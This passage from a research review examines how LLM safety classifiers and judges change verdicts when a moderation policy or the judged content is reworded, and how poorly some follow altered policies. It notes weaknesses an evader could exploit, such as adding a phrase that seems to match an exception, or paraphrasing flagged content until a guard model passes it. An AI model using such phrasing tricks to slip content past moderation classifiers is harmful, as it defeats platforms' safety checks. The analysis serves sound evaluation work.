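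In these figures, the switch flipped several times as many verdicts as any meaning-preserving rewrite did, which contradicts Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". Their conclusion is more plausible for smaller changes of meaning. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" produced no excess flips in DeepSeek (−2.5%), while moving an exception produced 9.1%. For Claude Haiku the two figures were 4.9% and 6.4%, and for Gemini 6.1% and 6.6%. Deliberately softening a rule could therefore change fewer verdicts than tidying up the policy's layout.

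### Clear and borderline cases

The excess flip rate for meaning-preserving rewrites was nearly the same on clear and ambiguous records, which makes the flips harder to excuse than if they happened only on borderline cases. ASSEBench has two human labels for each record, one given under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the labels agree and ambiguous if they differ, which is close to the distinction between clear and borderline cases.

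| Safety judge | Excess, clear cases | Excess, borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |

Gemini's excess on clear cases was 6.5%. Only about 10% of ASSEBench is ambiguous, and Weng and colleagues oversampled those records. Without that oversampling, roughly nine in ten of the flips caused by wording would be on clear cases.

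This differs from the pattern on Reddit, where O'Herlihy and Català found that repeated runs disagreed mainly on cases for which the rules were ambiguous. A verdict can stay the same on every rerun and still depend on the policy's wording. In one ASSEBench record, an agent republishes public-health material from a website, and the human label is "safe" under both standards. DeepSeek returned "safe" on all three original runs and again when the policy was in the passive voice. It returned "unsafe", citing copyright, when the policy used synonyms or put an exception first.

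Weng and colleagues also report that 18% to 43% of all flips were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear cases when the rewrite preserved the policy's meaning. This figure is less informative than the excess flip rates because it includes flips due to jitter and depends on the mix of records and rewrites in the test. GPT-5.6-sol scored 31% even though rewriting the policy flipped no more of its verdicts than rerunning the original did, so jitter could account for all of those flips.

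Switching between the strict and lenient policies flipped 30% to 68% of the four smaller judges' verdicts on clear cases, which human labellers had given the same label under both of the benchmark's standards. Weng and colleagues' two policies may differ more than the benchmark's standards do. If they don't, phrases like "when in doubt" had too much effect on the judges' verdicts.

### Testing the result on exceptions

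The finding about exceptions is the most useful one for policy writers. One objection is that putting an exception first may make it more prominent, which a reader could reasonably take as a sign of what the policy's author cares about. Weng and colleagues reply that order does not imply priority and that a judge should apply the whole policy. That seems right for the weapons rule, because the exception covers the same tools wherever it appears. The researchers also recalculated the share of unreasonable flips without the exception rewrites, and it fell only to between 15% and 34%.

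They tested whether the effect is stable by repeating the original test later, trying 150 records from a third benchmark (ATBench), and writing a second policy based on ASSEBench's own risk categories. The table gives the excess flip rate from moving an exception.

| Safety judge | Original test | Repeat | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 2.7% | −0.5% | 6.4% |
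| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.6% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

DeepSeek is sensitive to exceptions under every policy, and Claude Haiku under all but the second. Gemini's excess from syntax changes fell from 10.4% to 2.1% when Weng and colleagues repeated the test, possibly because Google had updated the model in the meantime.

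The judges also ranked differently on the second policy. Across all three types of rewrite, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess of the four smaller judges (1.1%) to the highest (6.1%), while Claude Haiku went from 3.6% to the lowest, 0.5%. Claude Haiku's plain flip rate still nearly doubled, from 4.3% to 8.1%, because its jitter rose from 0.7% to 7.6%. An operator can't assume that a published ranking of judges' sensitivity to wording will apply to a different policy.

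In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) also found trouble with exceptions. They had six inexpensive models check conversations between a counsellor and a client against 12 criteria. They wrote each criterion as a positive requirement, an equivalent negative, a requirement with a condition, and an equivalent requirement with an exception. In English, the models changed their verdict between the positive and negative versions in 12.1% of cases, and between the condition and exception versions in 11.0%.

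Han and Kim didn't subtract jitter, and no human checked that the versions were equivalent. Their models could also answer "not applicable", so some flips may be between "not applicable" and "met", which a moderator would treat the same way. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that reasoned before answering, did much better on a set of constructed cases. Its verdict never flipped between the English positive and negative versions, and flipped in 2.2% of cases between the condition and exception versions.

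Wording affects people's ratings too. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave reworded rating instructions to five models and ten human annotators. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.89 across repeated runs with the same wording. Across different wordings, their average fell to 0.40 or lower, depending on the averaging method, while the humans scored 0.80. Some of the rewordings were only loosely equivalent, though. One replaced "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend", and annotators rated the equivalence of the instructions at only 76 out of 100.

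One of the five models was gpt-oss-120b, the base model of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. Its kappa was 0.85 when judging whether an answer was correct and 0.15 when judging whether a reply was interesting. Verdicts may be steadier when the criterion is more concrete. But nobody appears to have measured an excess flip rate for gpt-oss-safeguard or any other dedicated policy-reading classifier. The nearest evidence is from *PolicyGuard*, where converting a policy to JSON changed at least 6% of verdicts. No one has given Weng and colleagues' rewrites to human moderators, who might also change their verdicts when an exception moves.

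### Are the flips an artefact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have exaggerated how sensitive language models are to wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. One traditional way of scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options and ignores the answer it writes. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates on one benchmark, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another language model checked whether the written answers matched the correct ones.

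Most of this criticism doesn't apply to safety verdicts. A judge that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" has little opportunity to give a correct answer in unexpected words, and Weng and colleagues used a lenient parser with up to two retries. Gemini is the exception, because it returned broken JSON for 153 of 735 rewrite verdicts. Counting each of those as a flip raises its excess from 7.6% to 26.6%. The lower figure describes the judge's classifications, but an operator whose software blocks posts when it can't read the verdict would experience something closer to the higher one.

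Individual answers also changed in Hua and colleagues' own data. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Answers were consistently right or consistently wrong for 73% of questions, but for only 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More than a quarter of the answers therefore switched between right and wrong at least once, while average accuracy hardly moved. Palla and colleagues saw the same pattern with their playlist requests. Hua and colleagues regard 73% as a high rate of agreement. They had no baseline of identical reruns, so some of the switching may be jitter.

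To avoid both problems, Bellibatlu and colleagues had their judges choose from a small, fixed set of labels and subtracted the jitter. Rewordings such as changing "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" still lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 points. The drop was 3.4 to 4.5 points when judges chose between two texts, and 18.1 points when they rated summaries from 1 to 5. Grouping those ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the 18.1-point drop to 7.4. A platform that asks for a severity level should therefore expect more flips than one that asks only whether a post breaks the rule.

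Together, these studies suggest that rewording a policy without changing its meaning typically changes a few per cent of yes-or-no verdicts, beyond those that change through jitter. The figure is close to 10% for some combinations of model and rewrite. The large swings in accuracy that Hua and colleagues criticise are a separate matter.

### Drafting a steadier policy

OpenAI wrote its user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, an organisation that publishes open-source moderation tools. They recommend dividing a policy into four parts:

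- instructions on the task and the form of the answer
- definitions of the key terms
- criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy
- four to six short labelled examples, close to the boundary and on both sides of it.

The guide says that the classifier can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page, is best. It advises writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a human.

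Much of this advice fills gaps in the six dimensions. The word "usually" makes a rule's force unclear, and a sentence on ambiguous cases supplies a default rule. In the guide's sample spam policy, for example, the classifier should lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear. If the marketplace followed the advice, it would define "gardening", say whether it includes clearing land, and add the machete listing as a labelled example. These edits would probably settle the verdict on the machete, but by changing the policy. They might help less with the clear cases on which Weng and colleagues' judges changed their verdicts.

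OpenAI suggests compressing each category of a long policy to 300 to 600 tokens, but a summary can easily drop an exception or shift a threshold. A team that compresses its policy should check the result on all six dimensions, as it would any other rewrite.

OpenAI gives no flip rates for policies that follow its advice and policies that don't, so there is no direct evidence that the advice makes verdicts more consistent. It does say that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to inconsistent enforcement. It released its ready-made policies on risks to teenagers partly for this reason. Developers who copy them word for word will use the same wording, but OpenAI encourages developers to adapt the text, which reintroduces variation in wording.

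Han and Kim offer some indirect support. The odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for criteria with negatives, conditions or exceptions as for positive ones. Adding one example of each kind to the negative criteria in English raised kappa between models from 0.78 to 0.85. So it probably helps to state rules positively and give examples, although agreement between models isn't the same as one model giving the same verdict under two wordings. A prohibition is also hard to state positively, because a list of what the marketplace's sellers may offer would be a different policy.

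### Voting across wordings

A majority vote over repeated runs doesn't solve this problem, because every run uses the same wording. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (a 2026 paper on judges of agents' work) found that such votes mainly remove sampling noise, with diminishing returns after three to five runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts that ask a judge to pick the better of two answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that, in research that repeated each evaluation 50 times, switching between equivalent prompts changed the majority outcome in a quarter of cases.

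An operator can instead write several equivalent versions of the policy, run the classifier once with each, and take the majority verdict. Suppose 80% of reasonable wordings of the weapons rule lead the classifier to flag a certain post. Two operators who each pick one wording at random will get different verdicts 32% of the time. If each takes the majority over five random wordings, they will differ about 11% of the time. As with repeated runs, voting helps little when the wordings are evenly split.

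Published results on combining several wordings of a prompt are encouraging, though none comes from safety classifiers. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) used two small models to label text, and agreement rose to about 0.95 when each label came from a vote over ten equivalent prompts. Subasic and colleagues found that combining five wordings restored much of the reliability their judges had lost. Their selective method keeps 86% of the benefit and uses about twice the compute of a single prompt, instead of five times. Weng and colleagues leave voting across versions of a safety policy to future research.

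*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* points out that voting makes verdicts more consistent without necessarily making them more correct. Voting also requires wordings that mean the same thing. If one of the five says "clearly tools for cooking or gardening", the operator is averaging two different policies. The size of the split helps identify posts whose verdicts depend on phrasing. An operator who already plans to run doubtful posts with 20 seeds could instead use four seeds on each of five wordings, which takes the same number of runs, and send the posts with split verdicts to a moderator.

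A more radical remedy is to classify posts without reading the policy. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) finds past cases that resemble a new post, and the current label of each sufficiently similar case counts as a vote. No language model interprets the rule, so rewording it can't flip a verdict. But when the marketplace changes its rule on gardening tools, somebody has to relabel the relevant cases, which is much of the work that putting the policy in the prompt was supposed to save.

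## Whether the verdict follows the supplied policy

A classifier can also give the same verdict across rewordings because it ignores the policy in its prompt. Suppose the marketplace opens a section for licensed knife dealers, where the rule is "Posts may offer blades of any kind". If the classifier still returns "violation" for the machete there, its verdict is consistent but wrong.

A judge can be robust to rewording and still respond little to changes in the policy. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) reworded the prompt for 13 judges in three ways that kept its meaning, and most judges' accuracy stayed the same. When they changed the policy so that many of the correct verdicts changed, most of the judges' verdicts still stayed the same.

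### The learned boundary

Developers train language models to recognise harmful requests, and the large developers broadly agree on what is harmful. A model has therefore learned a boundary between safe and unsafe content before it reads any operator's policy. Alloula and colleagues split a verdict into two steps. The model first identifies the content's category and severity, then decides whether such content is allowed. They treat the second step as an informal Bayesian update, in which training supplies the prior and the policy is new evidence.

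A hypothetical example shows how a model's prior can outweigh the supplied policy. Suppose training has left a model with odds of 99 to 1 that a post selling a blade is unsafe, and the knife dealers' rule shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of 20. The odds that the post is unsafe fall to about 5 to 1, so the model still returns "violation" with a probability of 83%. If the model had started with even odds, the same rule would have cut that probability to 5%. On this account, a policy has the most influence where training has left the model undecided.

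### Thirteen judges and an altered policy

The 13 judges were ten general models and three guard models (Llama Guard 4, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b). Alloula and colleagues ran each judge at temperature zero with five seeds. Their main test set had 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Annotators had recorded each prompt's category and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict for any policy built from those two facts.

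The base policy covered five categories, including self-harm, sexual content, and violence and hate. It allowed neutral information and classed anything more serious as unsafe. Deleting this policy from the prompt changed the judges' average accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. An operator who got a good score with a conventional policy could easily conclude that the classifier was following it, when the classifier would have scored about as well without it.

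Alloula and colleagues then altered the policy in two ways. One variant classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed every mention of a listed category as unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. More than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but on average only about 5% did. The 5% may overstate how well the judges followed the altered policies, because it includes jitter and any changes in the wrong direction.

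As a control, Alloula and colleagues gave the judges an absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges scored above 95% on 240 sports and non-sports texts, so they could follow an unfamiliar instruction. Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse. The researchers also applied the sports policy to the 779 original prompts, none of which mentions a ball sport, so "safe" was always correct. Most judges called even the harmful prompts safe, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small Cohere model, got 15% to 45% of them wrong.

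That last result doesn't fit the simplest version of the Bayesian account. If training had made the models nearly certain that these prompts were unsafe, a rule about ball sports shouldn't have changed most models' verdicts. Perhaps a wholly strange policy signals that the usual safety judgments don't apply, while a familiar policy with one altered line still produces the usual verdict. If so, operators have reason to worry, because most real policy changes are small edits to a conventional text.

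The judges followed the supplied policy more often when their instructions did not mention safety. Alloula and colleagues kept the same five categories but asked the judges to sort prompts into "1" and "2" instead of "unsafe" and "safe". The altered policies then changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had under the original labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe items and the accuracy on unsafe items, so guessing scores 50%.

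| Material judged | Policy | Labels "safe" and "unsafe" | Labels "1" and "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Base | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Prompts | Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Prompts | Every mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Prompts with replies | Base | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Prompts with replies | Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Prompts with replies | Every mention unsafe | 68.4% | 49.4% |

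For the first variant on prompts alone, the new labels recovered all the accuracy lost to the policy change. But in the last row, accuracy fell by 19 points to the level of guessing, so extra flips are not always correct. Across the study's three datasets, the numbered labels did better in eight of ten comparisons under altered policies. The numbered prompt also spelled out both outcomes for each category, which may account for some of the gain. It no longer called the task a safety check, so an operator who keeps that description and only asks for a 1 or a 0 has not reproduced the experiment.

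Judges that responded well to one altered policy tended to respond well to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability had no significant correlation with accuracy under the base policy, so an ordinary benchmark won't show which judges follow unusual rules.

The same study offers some evidence that weak priors make a model more receptive. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the new term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations had almost no effect. Judges changed their verdicts about twice as often on these prompts as on the multilingual ones, which mostly used words already familiar to the judges.

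### Removing and reordering rules

*LPG* uses a more direct test, deleting the violated rules. It applies this test to Qwen3-4B, a small general model, with and without written reasoning, and to DynaGuard-8B, a guard model fine-tuned to apply user-written policies. A second test changes only the order of the rules, using the original, reversed and random orders.

| Model | Verdict changes to "safe" when the violated rule goes | Verdict stays the same across rule orders | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders |
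|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard-8B was steadier than plain Qwen3-4B when the rules were reordered, and it was the most accurate of the three models when they were in their original order. Yet it responded to the missing rule only about half as often as Qwen3-4B. It behaved like a moderator who keeps removing machete listings after the marketplace has dropped its weapons rule. *LPG* suggests that fine-tuning had weakened the model's ability to reason about policies. However, DynaGuard competes with the paper's own guard model. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the first column counts items that a model had already called safe.

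Reordering independent rules doesn't change a policy's meaning, so those verdicts should not have changed. The team ran items one at a time at temperature zero, which removes most sources of random variation, although DynaGuard's software seems to leave some random sampling on. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that always reasons, had the lowest consistency, at 65.7%.

Reasoning improved Qwen3-4B on both probes but raised the time per item from about a quarter of a second to nearly ten seconds. The comparison doesn't establish that the model's written reasoning determined each verdict.

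Deleting the whole policy had a much larger effect here than in Alloula and colleagues' test. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, and the models missed nearly every violation. The rules probably explain the difference. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that DynaBench, DynaGuard's training benchmark, contains rules such as "Never use emojis". No model could infer such a rule from its training, though it could easily infer a ban on inciting violence.

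### Long policies and rules that interact

Zhang and colleagues built SafePyramid to find out what makes policies hard to apply. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model has to name every rule that the conversation violates, which is much harder than giving a single verdict.

- Level 0 has about 16 rules per policy, and the model can check each one separately. Some are on the right topic but irrelevant to what happened.
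- Level 1 has about 29 rules and adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn acceptable conduct into one.
- Level 2 has about 33 rules and expresses the whole policy in invented concepts, so that familiarity with ordinary safety rules doesn't help.

The researchers also tested models on one rule at a time, along with the relevant exceptions and conditions, and then combined the answers. The table shows how often the resulting list of violated rules was exactly right.

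| Model | Policy supplied | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
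| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest main score on the benchmark, which gives credit for near misses, although Claude Opus 4.7 has more exact matches at Levels 0 and 2. DynaGuard-8B, tested one rule at a time, was exactly right in 6.5% of cases at Level 0 and almost never at higher levels. The researchers weren't promoting a rival guard model, so this is independent evidence of DynaGuard-8B's weakness.

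Exact matching is strict because one error among the 29 rules makes the whole list wrong. If errors were independent, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's 2.0% exact matches at Level 1 would imply an error rate of about 13% per rule, and the 42.3% it reached when given one rule at a time would imply about 3%. A marketplace that only needs to know whether a post breaks any rule would see fewer failures than the table suggests. There is also no human baseline, so nobody knows how often a trained moderator would produce a perfect list.

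The gain at Level 1 suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply most rules individually but fails when it has to connect them. Level 1 inputs averaged about 2,800 tokens, including the conversation, well within the roughly 10,000 that OpenAI says the classifier can handle. A policy can therefore fit in the prompt and still be too complicated for the model to apply. But Level 1 adds both rules and dependencies, so the benchmark can't show how much of the failure is due to length alone.

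To split up a policy, somebody has to decide which exceptions belong with which rule, and a policy of 29 rules then needs 29 runs per post instead of one. The marketplace could reduce the number of runs by grouping its rules on weapons in one prompt and those on counterfeit goods in another. Splitting also did little to raise GPT-5.5's average score, and its exact matches at Level 0 fell.

For most models, exceptions caused most of the errors at Level 1. A typical mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, while overlooking facts that ruled it out. A seller could exploit that weakness by adding "great for clearing brush" to an advertisement for a combat knife.

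Level 2 remained hard even when judges took its rules one at a time. The ball-sports policy was just as remote from ordinary safety rules, yet most judges found it easy, so novelty alone can't explain the low scores. Level 2 combines novelty with a long list of interacting rules, and more reasoning helps with that combination. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from its low setting to its highest added 14.5 points to its main score at Level 2 and 5.5 at Level 1, but made little difference at Level 0.

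### Training on changed policies

A model trained on examples in which machetes are always violations can get the right answer without reading the rule. Two groups have tried to prevent this by training models on the same content under policies that require different verdicts.

*PolicyShiftGuard* does this for images. The first stage of training shuffles the order and names of the rules so that the model can't rely on their position. The second stage shows the model an image with a policy that blocks it, then the same image with a policy that permits it. Besides rewarding the correct label in each case, the training applies a penalty to the pair:

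penalty = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permitting policy)]).

Here s is the model's score for "violation" and m is the gap that training requires. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.8 under the permitting one, the penalty is 0.8. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score under both, so its penalty is 1.

The benchmark credits a pair only when both verdicts are right, so a classifier that ignored the policy would score zero, and random guessing would score about 25%. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 4.8% and Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6%, both below chance because they usually gave the same answer under both policies. Training raised the base model's score to 72.1%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 50.6%.

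The pairing mattered more than the additional examples. Without the penalty on pairs, the second stage lowered the model's average F1 score from 72.9 to 59.2. With the penalty, it raised the score to 76.9. The model was still more accurate on the kinds of policy used in training (86.3%) than on new ones (69.9%). People averaged 89%.

Training the model to reason before answering lowered its F1 score to 64.6, which seems to contradict the results for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.5. But reasoning helped general models that had no such training. For example, it raised the paired score of Qwen3.5-4B from 4.4% to 17.8%. Reasoning may compensate for a skill that a model lacks without being the best way to teach that skill.

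Bai, He and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to text and images together in *SingGuard*. They widen rules, narrow them or add exemptions, then relabel each item under the edited policy. Their test has 500 items for each combination of old and new verdicts. The table compares SingGuard, in the mode that reasons through the rules, with the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Verdict under the usual policy | Verdict under the supplied policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
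|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | | 64.7% | 74.2% |

SingGuard improved on both groups for which "unsafe" was correct and got slightly worse on both for which "safe" was correct. Part of the improvement could therefore come from flagging more of everything. That can't explain all of it, because the model caught 21 percentage points more of the violations while its false alarms rose by only about two points. Still, it became no better at permitting what the usual policy bans, which the knife dealers would need it to do. It also missed 43% of violations of newly added rules.

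The comparison also shows that general models and specialised guards can make opposite errors. The general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, usually allowed content once no rule banned it, but missed most violations of new rules. The specialised guard, DynaGuard-8B, usually kept flagging content after the relevant rule was removed.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges are broadly not steerable, but the judges that Weng and colleagues studied responded readily when a strict policy was replaced with a lenient one.

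| | Weng and colleagues | Alloula and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Five general models | Ten general models and three guard models |
| Content | Records of AI agents' actions, with many borderline cases | Prompts to chatbots |
| Change to the policy | Which way to lean when in doubt | Which categories and levels of severity are unsafe |
| Verdicts that should have changed | Unknown | More than 15% |
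| Verdicts that did change | 32% to 70.5% | About 5% on average |

The percentages measure different things. In Alloula and colleagues' test, a perfect judge would have changed little more than 15% of its verdicts, so the judges made at most about a third of the required changes. Weng and colleagues had no correct number to compare their results with, and some of their judges may have responded too strongly.

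The two kinds of edit also require different changes in the model's behavior. "When in doubt, answer unsafe" pushes every verdict toward unsafe but doesn't define doubt, so it can work without changing where the model has learned to draw the line on any particular subject. Making all mentions of self-harm safe requires the model to reverse a specific judgment that its developers trained into it. One of Alloula and colleagues' variants was simply a stricter policy, so strictness alone doesn't explain the difference. But that variant banned requests for help and neutral information, which models have learned to treat as clearly safe rather than doubtful.

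The content probably matters too, since models may have weaker priors about borderline records of an AI agent's actions than about sexual content or suicide. Alloula and colleagues also told their judges not to explain their answers, which may have worsened some judges' performance, given how much reasoning helped Qwen3-4B.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the fewest verdicts in Weng and colleagues' test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least steerable judges in Alloula and colleagues' test. Some of the difference between the two headline figures could therefore come from the choice of judges. Testing the same judges on both kinds of edit, using items with a known correct verdict under each policy, would show how much.

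## Rewording the content being judged

An operator can settle on one wording for its policy, but it can't choose how users word their posts. Two sellers with the same machete will describe it differently, and neither knows which phrases affect the verdict. Deliberate evasion is a separate problem, because evaders keep rewriting a post until it gets through, while ordinary users write it once and get whatever verdict results.

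### How a paraphrase crosses the threshold

Suppose a guard model scores each post by the probability that the policy allows it, and returns "violation" for any score below 0.5. The scores in this table are invented.

| Wording | Safety score (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Selling my father's machete, great for clearing brush" | 0.56 | No violation |
| "For sale: machete that belonged to my dad, ideal for cutting back brush" | 0.44 | Violation |

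The facts haven't changed, but the model computes its score from the words, and "cutting" may have appeared in violent contexts more often than "clearing" in its training data. In log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the score falls from 0.24 to −0.24. A fall of the same size would lower the probability for a bread knife listing from 0.95 to 0.92, which wouldn't change the verdict. Small effects of wording should therefore mostly flip verdicts on posts that are already near the threshold.

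Real guard models' scores sometimes shift much more. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard model scored two chatbot refusals. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41. The difference is about 4.3 in log-odds, nearly nine times the drop in the invented example. The sentences don't mean exactly the same thing, but both decline to answer, which is safe, so the correct verdict is the same. The word "unsafe" may have lowered the second score.

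Wording can also affect the verdict through the classifier's written reasoning. If the word "cutting" steers the reasoning towards weapons, a classifier that reasons before giving a verdict could go from a confident "no violation" to a confident "violation" without producing a score near 0.5.

### Six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos at Qualcomm tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. The classifiers scored chatbot responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for research on hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the responses and was told to paraphrase each one while keeping its meaning and tone. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that the same model judged not equivalent to the original.

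They grouped the original responses by safety score and counted a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got the opposite label.

| Guard model | Flipped, original score 0 to 0.25 | Flipped, 0.25 to 0.75 | Flipped, 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
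| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

High rates in the middle band are to be expected. More surprisingly, between a third and three quarters of the responses that the guards confidently classified as unsafe had a paraphrase that they classified as safe, while fewer than 1% of the confidently safe responses had a paraphrase classified as unsafe.

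Some of the inconsistency may come from paraphrases that change the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their paraphrase filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar (at least 4 out of 5). A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but accepted only 7% of the pairs it should have. The filter probably does better on real paraphrases, since only about a quarter of the test pairs were very similar to begin with. Even so, one of the paper's examples turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lifted Llama Guard 8B's score from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence changes the meaning by allowing in people with permission. A language model that paraphrases an ugly sentence may well produce a politer one, and a guard could be right to score it as safer.

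*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of safety judges by researchers at Meta, avoids paraphrases for this reason and perturbs prompts with random strings instead. It warns that paraphrases are especially risky when the judge applies a specific policy, because a small change in wording can greatly change how the policy applies.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested refusals that people had written and checked by hand, pairing each with a range of prompts. With Llama Guard 8B, "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" had an average safety score of 0.98, but that average hid at least one complete failure. After at least one prompt, it scored 0.99 lower than the standard refusal, so the classifier rated the standard refusal almost certainly safe and this one almost certainly unsafe.

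### What these flip rates count

The rates in the table aren't comparable with the much lower rates, a few per cent, that Weng and colleagues found for reworded policies. Weng and colleagues compared one rewrite at a time, whereas Pinneri and Louizos count a response as flipped if any paraphrase flips, so their measure grows with the number of paraphrases. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question with four paraphrases, one of which flips. The flip rate is 100% if any flip counts and 25% if each paraphrase is compared separately.

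If each paraphrase flips independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of n flips is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of flipping the verdict, the chance of at least one flip is 5% for one paraphrase, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Verdicts on paraphrases of the same response tend to flip together, so the actual chance rises more slowly, but adding a paraphrase can never lower it. With ten independent paraphrases, a 6.7% chance of a flip on each is enough to give a 50% chance of at least one.

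The bands also differ greatly in size. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the number of responses in each, but we can infer something about the sizes from their percentages. A rate of 0.06% is possible only if Granite Guardian 8B's top band held at least 1,500 responses. The paper also lists a flip rate for all the responses that each guard scored below 0.5, and each of those six rates matches a whole number of responses out of a group of fewer than 60. For example, 79.49% is 31 out of 39, and 59.09% is 13 out of 22. It is unlikely that all six would match if the groups numbered in the hundreds. The guards probably flagged only a few per cent of the responses, and the high flip rates apply only to those.

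The paper's average flip rate gives the three bands equal weight. For Llama Guard 8B the average is 44.5%, though probably only 1% or 2% of all responses had at least one flip. The higher figures still matter to anyone whose post gets flagged, because for each of the six guards, more than half of the flagged responses would have passed in at least one other wording.

### Languages, dialects and formats

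Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are fixed-category guards, and the experiment did not vary the policy for any of the six. Nobody appears to have published how often paraphrasing the content flips the verdict of gpt-oss-safeguard or another dedicated policy-reading classifier.

The closest evidence concerns translation. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) generated policies and dialogues from questions written by African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts, then translated both into ten African languages with Google Translate. The table gives F1 scores.

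| Policy-reading classifier | Everything in English | Only the dialogue translated | Dialogue and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |

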